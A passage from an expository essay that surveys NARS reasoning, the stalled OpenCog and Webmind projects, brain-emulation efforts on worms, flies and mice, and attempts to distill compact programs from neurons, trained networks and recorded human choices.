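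Confidence also limits how far the next *k* observations can move the frequency. With ten swans observed and *k* = 1, one more swan must leave the frequency between 8/11 (0.73) and 9/11 (0.82). That range is 1/11 wide, which equals one minus the confidence.

Now suppose a second source reports five other swans, of which only one was white. On its own, this evidence has a frequency of 0.2 and a confidence of 5/6, or 0.83. NARS combines the two beliefs by adding up the evidence:

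- *w*⁺ = 8 + 1 = 9 and *w* = 10 + 5 = 15
- *frequency* = 9/15 = 0.6
- *confidence* = 15/16 ≈ 0.94

The frequency falls sharply, but the confidence rises even though the sources disagree, because confidence measures how much evidence there is, not how consistent it is. NARS also records where its evidence came from so that it doesn't count the same swans twice.

Other rules produce new beliefs. From "this bird is a swan" and "this bird is white", NARS can guess that swans are white. One bird gives at most one unit of evidence, so with *k* = 1 the guess has a confidence of at most 1/2. Its confidence can rise as NARS observes more birds. NARS thus learns from examples by reasoning, and a person can follow each step.

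The arithmetic doesn't determine which beliefs NARS should combine next, and a million beliefs form about 500 billion pairs. NARS gives each task and belief a priority, spends a little time on many of them, and reports the best answer it has found so far, though it may give a different one later. This lets it respond when time is short, but its success depends heavily on how well it sets the priorities. In OpenCog, attention allocation sets the priorities.

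NARS has had some practical use. Engineers at Cisco worked with Wang's group to connect an open-source version, OpenNARS, to street cameras. A neural network recognised people and vehicles, and OpenNARS reasoned about their positions to flag hazards such as a pedestrian crossing in the wrong place. This division of labour was sensible, but it left the hard problem of vision to the neural network.

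In 2023 Ali Beikmohammadi and Sindri Magnússon compared another version of NARS with Q-learning, a standard method of learning from reward, on a set of small simulated tasks. NARS was competitive with Q-learning, particularly where the same action could have different results. The tasks were similar in size to those that Veness's approximation of AIXI learned. The results show that the logic can learn by acting, but not whether the same logic could handle a conversation or a job.

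### Why so slow?

Defenders of these projects blame a shortage of people and money. OpenCog's developers said they had put off several tasks for lack of staff, and Goertzel joked that Hyperon would be much better funded if he had thought of inventing Bitcoin in the 1990s. The small scale of the field supports their explanation. The four prizes that the AGI Society offered at its 2026 conference totaled $3,500.

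A lack of resources doesn't easily explain Webmind's failure, because at its peak it had more than twice as many employees as Cyc. But its money lasted only about three years, and much of the staff worked on products. Cyc had steady funding for four decades and didn't reach its goal either. More money would surely have produced more software, but nobody can say how much closer it would have come to general intelligence.

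Defenders also argue that the usual tests are wrong for AGI. A program written for a fixed task will probably beat a general one at it, so benchmarks favor narrow work. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, discuss how hard it is to find suitable tasks and propose seven scenarios as milestones. Goertzel also argues that synergy between a system's parts makes partial progress hard to see, since a system with most of its parts may show far less than most of the full system's intelligence.

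The point about fixed tasks is a good one, but it is weaker than it was. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions, and the system must work out the goals. This is close to what the founders of the field asked for in 2006. In the AGI Society's own evaluation, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under standard conditions.

Goertzel's argument about synergy may be true, but it leaves outsiders with no way to tell a system that is three-quarters finished from one that will never work. Goertzel himself had the same difficulty with Webmind, when he felt almost there in 1999 and again in 2000. Critics say that OpenCog's parts never combined into a working whole, and that nobody measured whether adding knowledge or computing made it reliably more capable. The developers' own account of why they started again supports much of this criticism.

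The claim of synergy would be fairly easy to test on a small scale by giving Hyperon unfamiliar problems and measuring how much worse it does when PLN, MOSES and attention allocation are switched off one at a time. If each part really helps when another gets stuck, removing any one of them should lower performance by more than that part contributes on its own, and the effect should grow as the Atomspace gets larger.

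## Simulated brains: worm, fly, rat and mouse

Goertzel never had a way to measure how close Webmind was to thinking. Sandberg and Bostrom argued in their 2008 roadmap that brain emulation has a well-defined goal, whereas nobody has a clear measure of how far away artificial intelligence is. Emulation researchers can count the neurons they have mapped and check whether a simulated animal behaves like the real one.

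### How much detail to copy

In "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap", Sandberg and Bostrom call a model a simulation if it reproduces a system's outward results, and an emulation if it also reproduces the internal causes of those results. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation of the brain needs, so the roadmap lists eleven levels. The highest treats the mind as a few modules, as classic AI does, and the lowest models quantum effects inside molecules. For six of the levels in between, the roadmap estimates the computing resources an emulated human brain would need to run at natural speed.

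| Level | What the model keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | When $1 million might buy that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| Spiking neurons | When each neuron fires, and the state of each connection | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents in small pieces of each cell | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
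| Metabolism | The above, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| Proteins | The above, plus proteins and the activity of genes | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2048–2093 |
| Single molecules | The position and speed of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

The roadmap's estimate for spiking neurons looks ten times too low, because its own assumptions of 10¹⁵ connections (ten times Aaronson's figure), 10 operations for each and 1,000 steps a second multiply to 10¹⁹ operations a second. A factor of ten matters little next to the uncertainty about which level of detail an emulation needs. Most of the experts at the workshop behind the roadmap guessed a level between spiking neurons and metabolism, and the estimates for those two levels differ by a factor of ten million.

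Brain emulation assumes that detail below some level doesn't matter. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. Physicists can predict how a laser's light builds up without following its atoms, but they can't predict a turbulent flow from a coarse description of it. Hanson's argument that brains insulate their signals implies that brains are like the laser.

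They also set out stages of success. In an early stage, the model produces basic activity typical of the species, such as the rhythms of deep sleep. In a later one, it shows the species' full range of behaviour and can learn as the animal does. Copying one particular brain comes only after that.

### The simplest spiking neuron

A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down, and between signals it drifts back to a resting value. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, which passes to the neurons it connects to, and its own voltage resets. The leaky integrate-and-fire model contains this and nothing else. In its simplest form, each time step works out a new voltage from the old one:

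```
V(new) = V + (Δt / τ) × (V_rest − V) + w × (E − I)

if V(new) ≥ V_threshold:  fire a spike and set V to V_reset
```

Here Δt is the length of the step, and τ (tau) sets how slowly the voltage leaks away. *E* is the number of excitatory synapses that have just received a spike, *I* is the number of inhibitory ones, and *w* is how far a single synapse moves the voltage.

For example, a neuron might have a resting and reset voltage of −60 millivolts, a threshold of −50, τ of 20 milliseconds, time steps of 1 millisecond and *w* of 0.25 millivolts. If it is at −54 when a spike arrives from a neighbour connected to it through 20 excitatory synapses, the leak changes the voltage by (1/20) × (−60 + 54) = −0.3, and the spike adds 20 × 0.25 = 5. The new voltage is −49.3, which is above the threshold, so the neuron fires and resets to −60. With only 15 synapses, the voltage would have reached −50.55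 and the neuron would not have fired. If no other spikes arrived, the voltage would have leaked to about −51 one millisecond later.

This takes a few operations per neuron and leaves out the cell's shape, its ion channels (the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane) and nearly all of its chemistry. More detailed models divide each cell into compartments and calculate the current through each type of channel in every compartment.

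### Forty years with the worm's wiring

*C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, should be the easiest animal to emulate. John White and colleagues published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, after about fifteen years of tracing nerve fibres by hand through electron-microscope images. Their map combined parts of several worms and showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions (direct electrical contacts between cells). A home computer can run a model of this size, but no model has reproduced the worm's behaviour from the wiring alone.

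OpenWorm, a collaboration of scientists and volunteers, has been trying to simulate the worm since 2011. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the project's simulated nervous system can make a simulated body crawl. But researchers have measured only a few of the worm's ion channels directly, so the project had to estimate the others from related channels in other species. Signals ran only from the nerves to the body, so the simulated worm couldn't react to its surroundings. A real worm searches for food when its supply runs out, and learns to approach smells it has come across with food.

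BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, also lets the body and its surroundings affect the nerves. It simulates 136 of the neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. This is its only behaviour, and it required the worm's wiring and a good deal of fitting, in which the builders adjusted the properties of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms.

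A 2023 experiment by Randi and colleagues helps explain the difficulty. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals called neuropeptides, which act on cells they don't touch. The worm's genes code for more than 300 neuropeptides, and no simulation covered by the 2025 report included them.

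As many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, although both crawl and feed normally. Much of the exact wiring evidently doesn't matter, though nobody knows which parts do. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to simulate a typical worm rather than copy a particular one.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

In 2005 the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which simulated pieces of rat cortex in much more detail than an integrate-and-fire model allows. In 2015 the project published a simulation of a block of 0.29 cubic millimetres, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Nobody had mapped the wiring of such a block, so the team generated it. They measured how densely each type of cell occurs, filled the block with copies of cells whose shapes they had reconstructed, and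 joined cells wherever their branches came close. Then they removed connections until the numbers matched measurements. They set the ion channels so that each simulated cell responded to current like a real cell in a slice of tissue.

By 2024 the project had a version with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its background activity was comparable to that of a living rat's cortex. When the researchers fed in signals imitating a touch to the whiskers, the response matched recordings to the millisecond. They also reproduced experiments in which biologists use light to switch off selected cells.

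The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac pointed out that tissue built this way is connected realistically only "in the statistical sense". It resembles an average piece of cortex, not any particular rat's, so it can't contain anything a rat had learned. Some of the tests were also a loose fit, since the model represents a part of the cortex that doesn't specialise in whiskers. Very different settings of the cells and synapses can produce much the same overall activity, so a match doesn't show that the model has the right internal causes. The simulated tissue also had no task to perform, and its builders judged it by whether its activity looked right, which is a poor test of a mind or an adding program.

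Markram's larger plan was to simulate an entire human brain, and in 2013 the European Union made the Human Brain Project one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. The next year some 750 neuroscientists signed an open letter attacking it, according to *The fly in the digital machine* (2026), a sceptical commentary on brain emulation. They thought it was too narrow and objected that its leaders had pushed research on cognition out of its core. Mediators accepted much of this in 2015. The project changed its leadership, put most of its effort into shared databases and software, and ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain.

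The critics had an interest in how Europe spent its research money, but they also had a good scientific case. Even Sandberg and Bostrom, who thought people could emulate a brain with little understanding of it as a whole, wrote that the builders must know something about its higher functions to tell which data matter and whether the result is right. In 2013 nobody had a wiring diagram of even a cubic millimetre of human cortex, so a simulation of the whole brain would have been mostly averages and guesses.

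### The fly: a whole brain and one adjustable number

The case for simulating from measured wiring became much stronger in 2024, when the FlyWire consortium published the first complete wiring map of an adult brain, from a female fruit fly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports about 130,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Software traced the cells through electron-microscope images, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes, or around 19 minutes per neuron. In 2018, tracing a fly neuron took 11 hours.

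Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a running model with very little else. The model has 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons. The strength of one neuron's effect on another is the number of synapses between them multiplied by a constant that is the same across the brain. The effect is excitatory or inhibitory depending on which chemical the neuron releases, which another program had already predicted. The researchers took the other settings from earlier studies and adjusted only the constant.

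The model correctly picked out a small set of neurons that make a fly groom its antennae, but the team tested it in more detail on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the base of it. Making the simulated sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second activated MN9 in every run. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 became active in only one of 100 shuffled versions. The result therefore came from the fly's wiring and not from a general property of large networks.

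The researchers then used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region would set off MN9 when active, and tested the predictions in living flies. The model picked 11 types, and when the researchers activated each one with light, 10 of the 11 made flies extend the proboscis. Of the 95 types it ruled out, four produced some extension. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. That percentage overstates its skill a little, because answering "no" for every type would have scored 87 per cent. But 11 types picked at random would have included only one or two that produced extension.

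Some of the model's failures probably come from what it leaves out. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, whereas real neurons are often active already. One type of cell, called Phantom, probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory cell, which lets a third become more active. In the model that inhibitory cell is already silent, so activating Phantom does nothing. Another type, Usnea, matters a great deal in real flies but not in the model. When the researchers blocked the production of neuropeptides in Usnea cells, the effect was the same as silencing them, so the cells probably act through chemicals that the map doesn't show.

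Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, pieced together earlier partial maps of the fly's visual system and repeated the result across the 721 columns of the eye's central field. This gave a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The maps provided the number of synapses in each connection, but not how strong a synapse is, how quickly each kind of cell responds or what its resting voltage is. Assuming that all cells of one type are alike left 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million without the maps.

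The team found the 734 numbers by training, without using any recordings from flies. They showed the network clips from an animated film and adjusted the numbers until a small additional program could read off, from the network's activity, which way everything in the picture was moving. Then they compared the model cells with 26 published studies of real ones. Some cells in the fly's visual system respond to light coming on and others to light going off. The ten best-trained models, taken together, gave the right answer for all 32 types where biologists knew it. The models also identified the fly's known motion detectors, the T4 and T5 cells.

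The network needed both the correct wiring and the training to predict well. With the correct wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, it still separated "on" cells from "off" cells but was poor at predicting which directions of motion cells preferred. Training without the detailed wiring also gave poor predictions. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions and got different settings that did the task about equally well, so the wiring and the task together don't determine a single set of values.

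### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported Eon's claim that a complete emulation, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, was driving a simulated body and producing several behaviours. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The posts drew millions of views.

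The company's technical account was more modest. According to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the company had joined existing models of the fly's brain and body so that together they could respond to a virtual environment. Neuroscientists asked how the brain model controlled the body when it seemed to have no model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The gap is serious because the neurons that move a fly's legs are in the cord, not the brain. Something other than the mapped neurons must have turned the brain's signals into coordinated steps.

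Kenneth Hayworth, a brain-preservation researcher who advised Eon, wrote that his most important advice had been not to say the company had uploaded a fly without "damn good evidence". He asked for a publication containing such evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* adds that Robin Hanson, another Eon adviser, reposted the comment.

A virtual fly can walk convincingly without a fly's brain. By 2025 other groups had trained artificial neural networks, with none of the fly's wiring, to make detailed virtual flies walk, turn and fly. Eon could test whether the wiring matters by shuffling the connection strengths, as Shiu and colleagues did in their study of feeding. If its fly still behaved much as before, the behaviour must have come from the body model. If the behaviour broke down, the wiring would be responsible for some of it. Even then, the fly would show only a handful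 of reactions, not the hundred or more distinct movements catalogued in real flies, or anything learned. Eon has said it plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to *The fly in the digital machine*.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, over 500 times as many as a fly. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, had funded the work since 2016, partly in the hope of finding better methods for machine learning. Before mapping the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons in the living animal over nearly 20 hours, so scientists can compare how a cell is connected with what it does.

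The map covers about 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain, and most of it is a first draft. By January 2025 people had checked and corrected about 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. The next projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres. Imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the fastest electron microscopes working in parallel and produce about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of data.

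The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain about $10 trillion. The eventual cost could be well above these figures because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace, or well below them because software is rapidly taking over the work of correcting tracing errors.

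Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a mouse brain. The roadmap projected that hardware able to run a mouse brain model made of simple spiking neurons would become available between 2008 and 2023. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that such a model needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which one graphics chip can perform, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which requires several chips. Researchers have run networks approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters, but these were hardware tests that used simplified neurons without any real brain's wiring.

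### What a wiring map leaves out

A map shows where the synapses are but not how strongly each one acts. Shiu and colleagues treated all synapses as equally strong, and Lappalainen and colleagues set the strengths by training. In 2020, before the MICrONS map, the Allen Institute built a model of a column of mouse visual cortex, estimating its connections from many separate experiments. The modellers matched its firing to recordings layer by layer, and it responded to moving stripes much like the real tissue. Three years later another group found that, despite this match, a different electrical signal in the model was wrong, and they had to change the strengths again.

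Electron microscopes also show little of the chemistry. Their images don't reliably reveal which receptors a synapse has, and they miss the chemical signals that spread between cells without a synapse. Newer methods swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses, and keep the proteins in place so researchers can label them. No one had mapped a whole brain this way by 2025.

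A map also records the brain at only one moment. It contains the results of what the animal has learned, but not the rules by which its synapses change. The connections in Shiu and colleagues' model are fixed, so their simulated fly can react to sugar but cannot learn to avoid a smell. Of the things a map leaves out, these rules matter most for intelligence. Turing's child machine was supposed to consist of little except a way of learning.

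In principle, researchers could fill these gaps by recording living brains and stimulating their neurons one by one. This is feasible in the worm. The fly has about 2 × 10¹⁰ possible pairs of neurons, but only about one in 10,000 has a direct connection, so researchers could skip nearly all of them. In a mouse, the tissue scatters light, and microscopes can't resolve single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres down. According to the 2025 report, there is no foreseeable method of recording all 70 million neurons at once. Anyone emulating a mouse or a person will therefore have to infer what a cell does from its structure and chemistry, using rules learned in smaller animals.

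### General ability and compact programs

No simulation in the 2025 report has anything like a general ability. The best of them reproduce a few circuits or behaviours, such as feeding and grooming in the fly or crawling in the worm. None, even of the worm, reaches the roadmap's stage of reproducing a species' full range of behaviour and learning. Nobody had yet met even the much more modest goal of running a whole fly brain in which all the neurons showed their normal background activity.

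None of these simulations has yielded a compact program for a whole brain either. Shiu and colleagues' model has one adjustable number, but it also needs a table of which neurons connect to which. Storing the table for 50 million synapses takes at most a few hundred megabytes, which is small for a computer. But the table only lists one fly's connections and doesn't explain how the fly chooses what to do. Deleting the neurons that stay silent would shorten the table, but the model would lose the behaviours those neurons take part in.

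The model of the fly's visual system comes closer. Its 1.5 million connections follow from 734 numbers and a table of typical synapse counts that repeats in every column, much as a genome's rules could generate a large network. This was possible because the fly's eye repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times, and because the researchers already knew what the circuit was for and could train the model on that task. The places where a brain keeps its memories are unlikely to repeat in this way. Nobody could yet write down the task for most of the human brain, and emulation appealed partly because nobody would have to.

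## Deriving a program from a neuron, a network or a person's recorded behaviour

Researchers have also tried to derive simpler programs from systems that are smaller than a whole brain or easier to record. Some have looked for simpler models of a single neuron or a patch of cortex, and some have turned trained neural networks into readable code. Others have fitted models to records of people's choices and answers. Each attempt does a small part of what Moravec wanted his compiler to do.

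An attempt to derive a program from a neuron, a network or a person's recorded behaviour can meet its own goal and still not give a short program for intelligence. The resulting program may predict what the system does without being able to do the same things, or it may reproduce the behaviour in a different way but be no shorter than the original.

### One neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, started from a detailed simulation of one rat pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type of cell in the cortex. The simulation models the cell compartment by compartment, with 12 types of ion channel and thousands of equations. The researchers fed it random patterns of spikes and recorded when it fired. They then trained an artificial neural network to predict the output from the input, one millisecond at a time, without giving it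 the equations.

They first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit (one artificial neuron between input and output) was enough. Its weights were easy to interpret. They were positive for excitatory synapses, negative for inhibitory ones, and smaller for older spikes. From the weights, the researchers could work out how fast the neuron's voltage leaked. Training had more or less rediscovered the short program that generated the data.

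The detailed cell was much harder to fit. Ordinary networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, failed. The researchers succeeded with a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every moment in time, but it needed seven layers of 128 channels each. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. Beniaguev had expected three or four, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021).

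The researchers scored each network by how often it rated a random millisecond in which the cell fired higher than a random one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and the seven-layer network scored 0.991. When spikes are rare, a model can score well on this measure and still predict many false ones. The integrate-and-fire neuron fired about twice a second, so false alarms in only 0.2 per cent of the silent milliseconds would add about two false spikes a second, as many as the real ones. Many of those false alarms probably fall within a few milliseconds of a real spike, and such small timing errors may not matter much to the next cell.

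Most of the difficulty came from one kind of synaptic receptor, the NMDA receptor. It passes more current when the voltage around it is already raised, so neighbouring synapses that are active together strengthen each other's effect. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer fitted it just as well.

Beniaguev and colleagues warned that their result gives only an upper limit on the neuron's complexity, since a much smaller network might exist that their training had failed to find. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) soon found one, which they described in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. It keeps a set of memory values, each of which fades at its own learned rate, and a small network with one hidden layer decides how incoming spikes change them. About 20 memory values were enough to follow the cell closely.

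| Network trained to copy the same simulated cell | Adjustable numbers needed for accurate spike prediction |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network | About 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| Leaky memory model | 53,000 |
| Leaky memory model that first sums neighbouring synapses | 8,000 |

The best known description of the same cell shrank more than a thousandfold. The five to eight layers therefore have more to do with convolutional networks, which have no memory and must work everything out from the recent input, than with neurons. Nobody knows whether 8,000 numbers is close to the minimum.

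All of these networks copy a simulation, so they also copy its errors. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of a given size copied human cells less accurately than rat cells, because human cells have larger dendritic trees and NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage.

This still helps brain emulation, because the convolutional network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation it replaced. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps the equations for the cell body and learns only the currents that flow in from the branches, making the model up to ten times faster than the full version. Hanson expected shortcuts of this kind, which simplify the brain's parts but leave its organisation as complicated as before.

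### Reading a small trained network

Researchers can inspect an artificial network far more easily than a brain, because they can read and change every connection strength. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used this access to work out how a one-layer transformer, a small relative of today's language models, did addition modulo 113. The answer in this task is the sum of two numbers from 0 to 112, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more.

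The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised those answers and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the sums it had not been trained on rose to nearly 100 per cent.

The network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a dial, much as people add hours on a clock. Take 100 + 50, on a dial with 113 marks:

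1. The marks are 360/113 ≈ 3.186 degrees apart, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees.
2. Adding the two turns gives 477.9 degrees, which is one full circle plus 117.9 degrees.
3. Mark 37 is at 117.9 degrees, so the answer is 37. As a check, 150 − 113 = 37.

The network has no angles as such. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with identities from school trigonometry. If *A* and *B* are the two angles, then

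cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = 0.75 × (−0.94) − (−0.66) × 0.35 ≈ −0.47

which is the cosine of 117.9 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer *C* by cos(*A* + *B* − *C*), which equals 1 for the right answer and less for any other.

On this dial, the wrong answer 38 is only 3.2 degrees away and would score 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score of 1 to be safe. The network therefore uses five dials, on which going up by one moves the hand 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks respectively. If all five count equally, 37 gets a total of 5, while 38 gets 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97 = −1.97.

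Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five dials from its output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced its remaining error by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of its 512 hidden neurons with simple formulas, and its accuracy didn't change. This is about as good as such evidence gets, but it took a lot of manual work, and they note that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks.

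The researchers recovered the network's own way of adding, not a short program for the task, which any programmer could write as `(a + b) % 113`. The network has about 226,000 weights, many times more than the 12,769 entries in a table of every answer. Its method matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the network. It would also help someone who had the network but didn't know what it was for, since a person who sees numbers turning on a dial will soon think of remainders.

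*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two methods that transformers can learn for the same task. The "Clock" resembles the method above, and the less familiar "Pizza" gives the same answers in a different way.

### Turning networks into code automatically

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to automate the process. They trained recurrent networks on tasks that involved turning one or two lists of 10 or 20 numbers into another list. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. For each task, their program, MIPS, searched for the smallest network that did the task perfectly and then converted it to Python.

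The conversion relies on the hidden state taking only a few distinct values. In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can stand for two bits, so MIPS tried every way of labelling the clusters with pairs of bits and kept the one that gave the shortest program. One bit turned out to be the current digit of the answer and the other the carry. With the variables renamed, the resulting code does this at each position:

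```
total = carry + digit_1 + digit_2
answer = 1 if total is odd, else 0
carry  = 1 if total > 1, else 0
```

This is the school method of addition, and nobody had told the network or MIPS about it.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when given examples of the inputs and outputs and asked to write the code. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed, and the two together solved 43. The benchmark favours MIPS because the researchers had dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. The comparison with a model from early 2024 is also a poor guide to how MIPS would compare with later language models, which are far better programmers. MIPS's more lasting advantage is that it doesn't depend on people having already written similar code.

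MIPS couldn't convert the networks that found the most common number in a list, because those networks kept a running quantity that varied continuously instead of forming clusters. In other cases, a little noise put a few wrong entries into the table of states. A person could still see the rule in such a table, but MIPS looked for a formula that fitted every entry and found none.

One task also shows that a correct program can be hard to understand. The task is to add up the last five numbers in a list. The obvious program stores five numbers, shifts them along by one at each step, and adds them. When MIPS ran without the steps that tidy up a network before conversion, its code had five variables, with starting values such as 198, −11 and 483, and mixed them together at every step. Both programs work and are about the same length, but a reader can easily see what is being computed only in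 the first.

Other researchers have tried training networks to be readable from the start. In November 2025, a group at OpenAI described small language models with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in Python code with the matching mark, they could isolate the connections responsible and follow them step by step. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the constraint made the models less capable, and the group had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

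That is small compared with the billions of weights in the language models that people use. By October 2026 nobody had turned a whole language model into readable code, or even shown that a much shorter program with the same abilities exists. Finding a small circuit for quotation marks doesn't make such a program more likely to exist, since a model could contain a huge number of small circuits with little in common, as Minsky believed the brain does.

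### A patch of mouse cortex

Researchers have neither the weights nor a complete simulation of a living brain, so they fit models to recordings. Wang, Fahey and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice watching videos (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Nature, 2025). They built a network that predicts each neuron's activity from the video and the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed.

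Most of the network is a shared core. The researchers trained it on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, froze it, and attached small new parts to it for each additional mouse. The core was meant to capture what is common to vision across mice, so that the new parts had to learn only the differences between animals.

They scored predictions by a normalised correlation, which divides the correlation between prediction and recording by the highest correlation a perfect model could be expected to reach. Even a perfect model would not match the recording exactly, because a neuron responds slightly differently each time a mouse sees the same clip. With the shared core, the typical score for a new mouse passed 0.65 after less than 30 minutes of recording, while networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour.

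The model also predicted responses to kinds of images that it had never seen in training, such as still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots and moving noise. For the striped patches it passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of ordinary video, while networks without the shared core again needed over an hour. Earlier models trained on natural videos had struggled with artificial patterns, so this result suggests that the core had captured something general about how the cortex responds.

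Squaring the score of 0.65 gives 0.42, so the model accounts for roughly 42 per cent of the predictable variation. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) compared how the model and the mouse organise their responses and found that the model processes visual input differently from the mouse. The paper calls the model only a "partial digital twin".

Wang's network also does not explain what the cortex does. It only predicts the activity of a mouse's neurons, whereas the fly network of Lappalainen and colleagues could detect the direction of motion because its builders had trained it to. Wang's network has no mechanism for recognising an owl or deciding to run, and someone would have to model the rest of the mouse before the predicted activity was any use.

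Other researchers have prioritised simple models. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* reports recordings of nearly 30,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of six mice, which saw tens of thousands of natural images. Networks with just two layers of image-processing units predicted about 70 per cent of the predictable variation in the neurons with reliable responses. The mice saw still images rather than videos, so this figure isn't comparable with Wang's. The result suggests that the first stage of vision has a fairly compact description, as Hanson supposed, though the stages where a mouse decides what to do may not have one.

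### Ten million choices

A person's recorded behaviour is easier to collect than the activity of their neurons. For *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues gathered more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, on tasks such as gambling, remembering and learning which option pays best. They wrote out each session in plain English, including the instructions and every choice, and used the resulting dataset, Psych-101, to continue training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

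Centaur takes a task description and a participant's choices so far, and predicts the next choice. It predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. It also predicted choices well when the cover story changed and in some new kinds of task. Binz and colleagues presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, which Newell had hoped Soar would become.

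Critics object to the word "theory". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts remarkably well, but questions whether matching people's behaviour shows an underlying likeness to the way they think. Block's lookup table is an extreme example of matching behaviour without that likeness. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers reported that Centaur could recall lists of up to 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven. This is a serious fault, because a model of human memory should fail where people do, and it shows up only outside the range of the usual experiments.

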